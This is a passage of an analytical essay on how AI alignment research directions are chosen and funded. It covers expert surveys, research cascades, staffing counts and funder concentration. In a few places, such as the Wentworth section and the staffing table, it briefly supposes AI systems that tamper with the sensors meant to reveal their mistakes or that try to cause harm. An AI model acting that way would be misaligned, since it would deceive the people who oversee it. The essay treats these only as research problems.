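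Some investors avoid this by not averaging. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, found that many prominent US venture capital firms let a single "champion" approve an early-stage investment over colleagues' doubts, but require a majority or unanimity for later, larger deals. According to a later version, *Catching outliers*, the firms say they do this to catch outliers. The researchers also built a model in which the single-champion rule can be the best one. The model assumes that each partner sees a different side of a project, the best projects are superb in some respects and flawed in others, and a few successes are worth far more than all the rest.

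Those assumptions fit research fairly well, but alignment funders can't use financial losses to identify poor judgment, as investors can. If a partner champions bad companies, the firm can see the losses and stop listening to that partner, whereas a grantmaker who favours hopeless ideas might go undetected for decades.

Several research funders give reviewers a "wildcard", which lets a reviewer choose one or a few proposals for funding against the wishes of the rest of the panel. EUI Library's *Wildcard in the review panel* lists the Villum and Volkswagen foundations as current users. The limit on the number of choices is essential. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of favouring any given mediocre proposal, about 41% of mediocre proposals will have at least one supporter.

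The closest thing to a track record comes from the NIH. About 1% of the grants that Li and Agha studied had scores worse than 50 and would normally have failed, but NIH staff funded them anyway. These grants drew more citations than their scores suggested. This is modest evidence that a person with discretion can find good work that a panel has marked down, at least when exceptions are rare. It doesn't show that any enthusiastic reviewer could do the same. Randomised evidence would be better, but Boudreau (2026) points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that there is little of it for peer review in general.

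### What alignment specialists rate highly

The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to collect expert judgments of this kind about AI safety. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied. Each respondent chose familiar areas and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), two statements about each:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
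- Tractability: an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. These areas came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
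| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom.

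The 53 replies were spread over 105 areas, which left only about five ratings for each, so the order is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

O'Brien and colleagues also name eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, though their detailed list has nine. Most are security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting their weights from theft. The others include eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has actually learned. "Not tractable" is a little strong, since the nine areas scored between 2.75 and 3.50 on a scale where 3 is neutral. One of them, understanding how language models reason, is also on the list of the 15 most promising areas. A funder with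 $100 million might reasonably start with these nine, because the survey covered only what $10 million could do in two years.

The score did not include neglectedness. The tractability question could in principle capture it, because it asks about *additional* money, and $10 million should achieve more in an empty area than in a crowded one. But respondents would have needed to know how much funding each area already received, and the survey did not ask them to consider it. The words "measurable" and "two years" also favour evaluations, which produce measurements almost by definition.

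The recruitment method probably matters even more. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the key publications in each area, so an area with very few researchers would also have very few raters. They dropped 29 of the 105 areas from the ranking because too few people had rated them. There is good reason not to trust an average when respondents lack expertise, but dropping these areas also removes the kind that a search for neglected work should examine.

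The results also overlap with what a major funder already wanted. Around the time of the survey, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for work on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, which is close to the area that ranked sixth. The survey can't show whether experts and funders agreed because they were both right or because they read the same papers and talk to each other.

### Language models as judges

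Language models might be able to judge research from outside this circle. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and tested whether language models could predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 pairs published after its training data ended. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64.4% and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, though models have improved a great deal since.

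*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses data from public leaderboards and also trains the model to explain its choice. In both cases, the model predicts which of two ideas will score higher on an existing benchmark. This could help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first, but it is much less useful for a research direction that has no benchmark yet.

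Picking the better of two ideas is also far easier than finding a rare success among many failures. Suppose the 77% figure carried over to neglected research, and the system's ratings of successes and failures formed two bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of failures would catch about 10% of successes. This ratio of ten to one is half of what Direction B needed to break even from a base rate of 1 in 1,000. At 64.4% accuracy, the ratio would be less than four to one.

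Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a model favours familiar ideas. If the more conventional idea wins 77% of the time, a model that always chooses it will score 77% and be wrong whenever the unusual idea wins. Systems trained on published results could easily learn this bias. The 2025 researchers also tested their system on unpublished ideas, which guards against memorised answers, but unpublished ideas can still be conventional. A better test would report accuracy separately for pairs in which the less conventional idea won, and funders should ask for that figure before letting a model screen proposals.

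## Why do researchers and funders crowd into the same directions?

When experts and funders favour the same directions, their agreement is strong evidence if each judged the work separately, but it may be worth little more than the opinions of the first two or three if they mostly copied one another. Copying is often sensible for each person who does it, so a field can crowd into a poor direction without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

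### When everyone copies

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built a simple model of this kind of crowding in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, an informational cascade starts when people do best by following earlier choices and ignoring their own information.

Suppose several grantmakers decide, one after another, whether to fund a new research direction. The direction is equally likely to be good or bad, so a grant initially looks about break-even. Each grantmaker then studies the direction and forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier grantmakers decided, but not why. Now suppose the direction is in fact good.

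1. The first grantmaker has only a private opinion to go on, and backs the direction with a probability of 70%.
2. The second can infer the first one's opinion from the decision. If their opinions match, the second makes the same choice. If they conflict, they cancel out and the second tosses a coin.
3. If both backed the direction, the third backs it too, even with an unfavourable opinion. The first grantmaker certainly had a favourable opinion and the second probably did, which leaves a 57% chance that the direction is good.

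Others therefore can't infer the third grantmaker's opinion from the third decision. The fourth grantmaker and everyone after are in the same position as the third. Two early rejections likewise lead later grantmakers to reject, whatever their own opinions.

The chance that the first two both back the direction is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2) = 0.595, and the chance that both reject it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the third grantmaker starts afresh. The group therefore ends up rejecting a good direction with probability 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. If each opinion is right with probability *p*, the chance of settling on the wrong choice is

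(2 − p)(1 − p) ÷ [2 × (1 − p + p²)]

| Each opinion is right | Wrong if deciding alone | Wrong after copying | Wrong if 11 people vote on separate opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |

People copy each other because it works better than deciding alone, but copying wastes most of what the group knows. It also starts quickly: if each grantmaker alone would be right 70% of the time, the chance that ten of them decide without starting a cascade is less than 1 in 2,000. Once a cascade starts, a direction with a hundred backers may have no more evidence behind it than it had with two.

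A respected leader can make this worse. If the first grantmaker is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, the second follows the first instead of tossing a coin. The whole group then relies on one opinion, and the group's error rate goes back up to about 30%. Alignment has a funder whose decisions everybody watches, so this version of the model may be more realistic.

The model leaves out some things that protect real funders. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that people would eventually settle on the right answer if they could see their predecessors' private information as well as their choices. A grantmaker who reads a colleague's written case gets some of that information. The size of a grant can also reveal how confident the funder was, which a plain yes or no can't. And if a direction looks clearly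 bad at the start, one favourable opinion won't change anybody's decision, so everyone rejects it without copying anyone.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, where opinions are right 75% of the time, the group reaches the correct cascade 81% of the time. That figure rises to 98% if an average of ten independent pieces of evidence become public over 1,000 decisions. One convincing public experiment could therefore do more for a neglected direction than a long campaign to persuade funders one by one.

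It is harder to show that a real fashion is a cascade. Surgeons removed millions of children's tonsils without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions removed tonsils at half the national rate and in others at three times that rate, and no one could find an explanation other than differences in medical opinion. That pattern fits a cascade, but doctors who trained together might also share a mistake without copying each other's decisions.

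One old remedy is to vote in reverse order of seniority. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court did this so that the juniors could not defer to their elders. Stubborn people also help. If every undecided grantmaker in the example followed their own opinion instead of tossing a coin, the error rate would fall from 25% to about 16%. Hinton and a few others similarly stuck to their own opinion about neural networks.

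### Credit can spread people out

Researchers might crowd into the same direction even if everyone judged the evidence independently and correctly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that one of two methods is more likely to work, so they all use it. That method happens to fail, and nobody has tried the other. Although each chemist chose reasonably, the community would have had a better chance of finding the structure if some of them had used the less promising method.

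To see how much hedging can help, take Directions A and B from the first section and treat them as two methods for solving the same problem. In one of Kitcher's formulas, *n* researchers give a method a success probability of

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

where P is the ceiling, still 40% for A and 10% for B, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. If *k* is 0.1, each new researcher closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one method can work. With 100 researchers, the possible arrangements include these:

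| Arrangement | Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the better method | 100 | 0 | 40.0% |
| Best split for the field | 57 | 43 | 49.7% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 83 | 17 | 48.2% |

The last row comes from Kitcher's most surprising idea, that ambition can achieve much of what a wise planner would. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. When all 100 researchers work on A, each has a 0.4% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have a chance of about 0.95%. This gives researchers a reason to move even if they don't believe B is the better method or care about the field. They keep moving until B offers no advantage, which happens here when it has 17 researchers.

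In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses a similar argument to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A runner-up in a crowded race gets little credit, so the rule makes less crowded races attractive.

However, *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule discourages replication, because a second team gets little credit for checking the first team's result. If many first results are false, the supposedly efficient division of labour depends on untested findings. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, so being first may not be enough to earn it.

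Prizes also fail to spread researchers across methods when one person can't achieve much alone. Suppose method B needs 20 people to reach its full potential, and the first few make very slow progress. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a lone researcher who moves from method A to B has only about a 0.07% chance of the prize, compared with 0.4% for staying, so nobody moves, even though B would be worthwhile with more people. If ten researchers move together, each has a 0.5% chance, which is better than staying. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors can help by taking their whole group with them. A funder could do the same for a neglected direction by paying for a team, whereas ten unconnected grants in ten different directions might all fail because each would have too few people.

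These models also assume more knowledge than researchers have. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) notes that everyone has to know what everyone else is working on. They must also know each method's prospects. Kitcher's chemists can tell when they have found the right structure, but alignment researchers mostly have to rely on proxies such as benchmarks, so ambition may not draw them to a direction that lacks one.

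### Would it help to talk less?

If copying contributes to crowding, reducing communication between researchers might help. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that it sometimes does, at least in a computer simulation.

The simulated researchers repeatedly choose between two actions, such as prescribing an old drug or a new one. They know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which. In each round they use whichever drug they think is better, see the results, share them with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

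The old drug's success rate is already known, and researchers who prefer it collect no data on the new one. If the new drug is better but does badly in early tests by chance, a fully connected group may hear about it at once and give up, leaving nobody to collect the data that would correct the mistake. If the researchers are in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some probably miss the bad results and keep testing. The ring reached the truth more often, but among groups of ten that found the right answer, the fully connected ones got there about five times faster.

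It is hard to find clear examples of scientists who went wrong because they communicated too much. The most popular example is peptic ulcers, which doctors blamed on stomach acid for decades before accepting that bacteria cause most of them. People usually say that a widely read negative result by Eddy Palmer in 1954 ended the search for bacteria, but his paper probably wasn't that decisive.

The simulation result is also fragile. In Zollman's version, the better drug worked 50.1% of the time, so detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about a million trials. If the drug worked 55% of the time, about 400 trials would be enough. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, re-ran the simulation with success rates of up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100 researchers and batches of up to 6,000 trials. The ring had a noticeable advantage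 only with few researchers, small batches and two almost equally good options. In easier conditions, less communication just slowed everyone down. In an earlier draft (2016), they called limiting communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

A neglected alignment direction may well meet the narrow conditions, since it has few researchers and little data, and it is hard to tell whether it beats the alternatives. But researchers don't need to stop reading each other's work. The group in the simulation fails because everyone stops testing the new drug, and a funder can fix that directly by paying someone to continue after the first disappointing results, and by paying for larger experiments so that bad luck matters less.

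### What happens in real fields

These are models of imaginary researchers. Three large studies of publication records give some idea of how much crowding matters in practice.

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that as fields grew, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to join the most-cited group. Chu and Evans suggest that when nobody can read everything, researchers fall back on the papers they expect others to know and give new ideas too little attention.

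That explanation is plausible, but citations measure attention, not progress. A mature field may cite the same papers every year because they are its foundations. Alignment is also still small enough for one person to skim. The finding applies more directly to machine learning as a whole, where many alignment researchers train, publish and look for jobs.

A study of the life sciences comes closer to showing cause and effect. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the specialties of 452 leading scientists who died while still active with similar specialties whose leaders were alive. After a death, the leader's collaborators published less in the specialty, while other researchers published about 8% more. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers, drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

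Since the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a specialty, this is good evidence that a leader's presence keeps some valuable newcomers out. Few of the scientists controlled journals or grant committees when they died, so the cause may be outsiders' reluctance to challenge them rather than any abuse of power. But an 8% rise is modest, and the papers the collaborators no longer wrote were a real loss. The result is a reason to fund newcomers who disagree with a direction's founders, but it doesn't justify cutting the founders' funding.

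New tools can also narrow what researchers study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and researchers engaged 22% less with one another's follow-on work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists to topics with plenty of data, where it helps most.

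The individual advantages are probably exaggerated, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is modest, and the study reaches back to 1980, so much of it concerns AI far weaker than today's. Still, the incentive is easy to see in alignment. An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments on a problem with an automatic score, but it is less help to a researcher who doesn't yet know how to state the problem. If funders count papers, they will mistake this difference in help for a difference in talent.

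### Does alignment select for easy problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, thinks something like this happened to the field well before AI agents could do much research. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that they study problems they can make progress on, not the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

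Wentworth's main explanation compares two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their answers. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters, but that it is much easier to see that he has results than to see whether they are useful.

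Differences in who continues can concentrate researchers on easier problems even if newcomers start out evenly divided. Suppose 100 people begin on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 40% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones. This can happen even if nobody copies anyone else or thinks the easy problems are more important.

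Companies may filter ideas too. In another of Wentworth's stories, the head of an AI company meets two prominent safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI, and the other's views leave some room for racing. Neither changes their mind, but the company backs the second thinker and officially adopts a version of their views that is even friendlier to racing.

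Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that are supposed to reveal its mistakes. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to begin and returns to something easier. She finds a reason only afterwards, such as that the easier work will help with near-term systems. Wentworth calls this "flinching away" and blames it partly on recruiting through student groups connected with effective altruism. He would prefer people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, working in their own community.

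The selection argument is the best part of the essay because funders can check its premise. They can look up whether they renew grants more often when there are papers to show, and what happened to the people whose grants they didn't renew. But as Wentworth admits, selection for easy problems would occur whether or not the easy problems were the right ones. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

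Many of his critics reject that premise. Some think that easier work teaches researchers things they can't learn by studying the hardest problem directly. One reviewer, writing below the essay, says that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting sensibly prioritises tractable problems. The history of neural networks partly supports this reply. The 1986 demonstrations of backpropagation were toy results too, yet the method later worked on a vast scale. But many other toy results led nowhere, and Bob can't know which kind he has.

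A second complaint is that the essay treats most of the field as one mistake, though the field includes interpretability, methods for supervising AI systems and demonstrations of danger that may persuade governments to act. These could fail or succeed for quite different reasons. Wentworth later made a partial exception for interpretability in the discussion. He still thought most of it was bad, but he was less worried about which work the field rewarded. The same reviewer repeats a point from the comments, that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answers that in alignment, poor work also gets more attention than good work. This stronger claim would need evidence about which papers and projects gain influence.

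The deepest disagreement is about which problems are hard. Many researchers in the directions Wentworth criticises believe they are already working on the central problem. For example, they don't accept that the known theoretical objections rule out debate as an alignment method, and they think several imperfect methods might together be good enough. Wentworth's account of flinching doesn't help settle this, because he expects people who avoid hard problems to always find a new justification, and so can treat any defence of their work as another sign of avoidance. A critic could just as easily say that theorists flinch from experiments that might prove them wrong.

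A second reviewer liked the account of flinching but doubted that researchers must always aim directly at the problem, since people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. The essay also split participants at the ILIAD conference, which Wentworth praises as a gathering of people who can make headway on the hard problems.

His proposed separate community has some merit even if he is wrong about the rest of the field. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that keeping groups apart and combining them later may help, because people can then learn from several cascades instead of one. But the groups must eventually combine. A separate group of physicists could start a cascade of its own, and its members would find it even easier to ignore criticism from outside.

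### When the crowd is right

In the cascade model, the crowd is still right three times out of four. A newcomer whose private opinion is right 70% of the time should therefore follow the crowd when they disagree. To go against it, the newcomer needs evidence that is more than three times as likely if the crowd is wrong as if it is right. A feeling that the popular work is shallow probably doesn't meet that standard, but a failed replication of its central result might.

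Small fields may also be right to concentrate. Under the assumptions in the table above, the first 14 researchers should all work on Direction A, and the 15th is the first who would do more good in B. Where a direction needs a critical mass of researchers, Kitcher finds that a field too small to fully staff even one method should put everyone on the most promising one. Such a field may accomplish very little if it puts one person on each of 20 directions.

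Concentration has practical benefits that these models mostly leave out. Researchers who study the same question can share code, datasets and trained models, which makes each new experiment easier to run. In interpretability, one group's tool for analyzing a model's internals can save every other group months of work. A popular direction also has enough specialists to notice mistakes, and enough people with a reason to replicate an important result before building on it. A researcher working alone in an empty direction may go on believing a false result for years. Part of a popular direction's advantage therefore comes from the number of people working on it, and a funder who moves money elsewhere also has to pay for new tools and for people to check the results.

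A funder can judge how much a direction's popularity is worth as evidence by asking the groups working on it why they started. If ten groups chose it independently, after different experiments or from different fields, their agreement is strong evidence that the direction is promising. But if most of them name the same two papers or the same call for proposals, the funder should disregard the number of groups and read the papers.

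## How concentrated is alignment research today?

Nobody keeps an official register of alignment researchers. The best recent figures come from one person's spreadsheet and a research company's yearly review. Both show most researchers working in a few directions, but their totals differ widely.

### Counting by organisation

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that 68 active technical organisations had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff in September 2025, up from roughly half that in 2022. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, estimated each one's staff from its website and gave each organisation a single label.

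Organisations labelled "interpretability" have about 122 FTEs between them. Those labelled "agent foundations", which try to define ideas such as agency and goals mathematically, have about 8. Agent foundations had 18 until the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) left McAleese's list of technical organisations in 2024. MIRI now appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group.

The ratio of 15 to 1 is crude, mainly because each entry has only one label. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety-related teams there, including teams for control, evaluations and model welfare. The ratio is still about 10 to 1 without Anthropic. Another third of the total, about 210 FTEs, is labelled "miscellaneous", which covers Google DeepMind and several organisations that mainly train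 or host researchers. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The count also leaves many people out. It starts from organisations known for safety work, so it misses academics who study the same problems in ordinary computer science departments, and it includes only one Chinese technical group, at Peking University. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. The 2022 version counted fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version counts more than 100 for the same year. If that pattern continues, the current total is also too low. Adding three missed people would hardly change the count for interpretability, but it would increase the count for agent foundations by more than a third.

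The company figures look especially low. McAleese counts 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guesses that the big AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Even that would be a small part of the workforce. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

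### Counting by direction

Arb Research estimates staff for each research direction, which suits the question better. Its review covers the year to November 2025 and links to about 800 papers and posts. These are some of the most heavily and most thinly staffed directions:

| Direction | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust how current models behave, mostly by further training | More than 500 |
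| Reverse engineering | Work out what computations a trained model performs | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they fail | 100 or more |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model | 100 or more |
| Natural abstractions | Study how different minds form concepts, and whether one mind's can be translated into another's | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Design a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1–10 |
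| Brain-like AGI safety | Find out how the brain produces social instincts, so that AI could have something similar | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 |

Arb Research's estimate for iterative alignment alone is nearly as large as McAleese's estimate for the whole field. Arb Research includes the company teams that turn a raw model into a usable product, which McAleese mostly leaves out. Some of those teams' work is alignment research by any definition, and some is closer to product development.

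Of the 64 directions with a staffing estimate, 5 have at least 100 people and 18 have ten or fewer. The eight theoretical directions with an estimate have 14 to 73 people in total, fewer than reverse engineering alone. That total is probably too high, because some researchers are counted under more than one direction. Arb Research gives no figure for agent foundations but names eight researchers as examples, so McAleese's estimate of 8 may be somewhat low.

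These numbers are rough guesses. The reviewers were not specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry. Control, which means getting useful work out of models that may be trying to cause harm, has an estimated staff of 5 to 50. Under the logarithmic returns in the earlier example, a tenfold range in staff means a tenfold range in the value of one more researcher. The researchers behind one entry also found that it listed real papers under invented titles and cited a critique that did not exist. Arb Research has since corrected the titles.

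The search's limited reach is a bigger problem for anyone looking for neglected work. Arb Research says it tried to include early and hard-to-explain ideas but generally failed, and mostly captured work that people can already write papers about. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 known safety researchers, posts from two forums, and links from newsletters, conferences and Twitter. An anthropologist or control engineer with a useful idea would probably use none of those terms. Most of the top sleeping beauties became famous through other disciplines, and a search like this would have trouble finding the next one.

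Broad labels can also hide gaps. Work on evaluations has grown so much that Arb Research now gives it its own section. Yet Arb's list of inactive work includes the "science of evals", the study of how to make evaluations reliable, though the list links to an exception. A funder who saw only the total for evaluations would think the whole area was crowded.

### Where the money comes from

The newest public figures on funders are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, itself a small funder, gives these estimates of donations in 2026:

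| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes |
| Six smaller funders | $93 million | Four do |

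The total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving supplies 54% of it. Another 2026 estimate, with a stricter definition of AI safety, is about $1.6 billion, three quarters of it from Coefficient Giving.

Both figures cover more than alignment research. Manifund's $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving covers all catastrophic risks, although Coefficient Giving's own forecast for its AI safety work alone is now higher. The OpenAI Foundation's figure includes defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the foundation had not published a list of these grants by November. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to each other. Technical work gets only part of the remaining money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and growing the field, and $157 million of its giving that year went to technical safety.

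Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of the total and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

By Manifund's figures, N rose from about 1.9 in 2025 to about 3.0 in 2026. Funding has become less concentrated, but it is still as concentrated as if it came from about three funders of equal size, rather than thirteen.

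Some of these funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also paid for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in SFF's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the other $34 million, and both back Lightcone Commons. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all long been in the field. Growing public concern about AI had not yet brought in many large new donors. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, which is welcome but small compared with Coefficient Giving's funding.

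### The money still to come

Giving by AI companies' owners could soon be far larger than all of this. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will have about $370 billion to give away. If they spend 10% a year, they will give about $37 billion annually. TNW reports that the annual figure in Ransohoff's model approaches $100 billion if company values double and donors spend faster. A fall in share prices would reduce the figure just as sharply.

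Most of this money will go to other causes, such as medicine. But if 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, it would match everything on Manifund's list.

More donors would not necessarily mean more people deciding which research to fund. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. If hundreds of employees give through one organisation, its grantmakers still choose what to fund. Employees who choose for themselves may favour the kinds of research they know from work, which are already the best staffed. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving has "basically no idea" how much it will receive, because the Anthropic donors will each decide for themselves.

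A few funders are trying to stay independent of this wealth. According to Manifund, Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies for charitable reasons, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

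### Does concentrated money narrow the research?

Suppose a good but strange proposal has a 30% chance of approval from any one funder. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the three share advisers and read the same forums, the chance may stay close to 30%. Bad proposals also get more chances when funders disagree, so this favors a variety of funders only if somebody follows up on the results.

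A researcher with an unusual proposal may have few chances to apply for funding. The five biggest funders in the table take no general applications for AI safety work. The funders that accept them account for about 8% of the expected money. Coefficient Giving runs calls on particular themes, including one for founders of new organisations, but it mostly finds grantees through its own research, which works well for people its staff already know about.

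Funding for small grants, which suit untested ideas, has been unstable in recent years. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, made only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, has started a successor and says this niche needs many more funders and evaluators. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has filled some of the gap with 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000, which is enough to pay for a first experiment but not for a year's work.

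Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) provides the best evidence that one funder can move the whole field. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team concluded that the field's main shortage was no longer useful research paradigms but money and people. It then published its 2025 call for proposals. Its technical giving that year, across more than 200 grants, was more than three times the $46 million it gave in 2024. It makes sense for a funder who believes good paradigms already exist to expand them, but if that belief is wrong, nobody else has the money to correct it quickly.

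Berger seems aware of the danger. The letter says that Coefficient Giving is spreading its bets and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It also warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. But a funder can avoid that trap and still miss a direction that none of its staff find promising.

AI companies provide most of the funding for iterative alignment, the most crowded direction, so philanthropists can't have caused the biggest imbalance. The learning-theoretic agenda has only three people but four listed funders, including Coefficient Giving, so a lack of money is probably not what keeps it small. Few people have the mathematics for it, and fewer still want to spend years on it. Groups can also find more than one backer. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced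 commitments to the safety organisation in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. This makes FAR.AI less dependent on any one of them, but it also shows several funders choosing the same grantee.

Depending on a few funders is riskiest for research directions with very few people. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, a leading researcher on natural abstractions, citing public statements it found objectionable. Perhaps ten people work on natural abstractions, so a decision about one person's statements could noticeably change the research.

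None of this proves that concentrated funding has narrowed alignment research, since researchers and funders may both be right about which directions to pursue. A better test is now possible with Manifund's Trace database, which records more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, going back to 2007. Nobody appears to have sorted these grants by research direction yet. Doing so could show whether small funders back different work from Coefficient Giving, and whether applicants changed their topics after the 2025 call.

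### What a headcount can show

A headcount can show that a research direction is neglected. Agent foundations is neglected by these figures, and it would still have far fewer people than interpretability after any plausible correction for uncounted academics or mislabelled staff.

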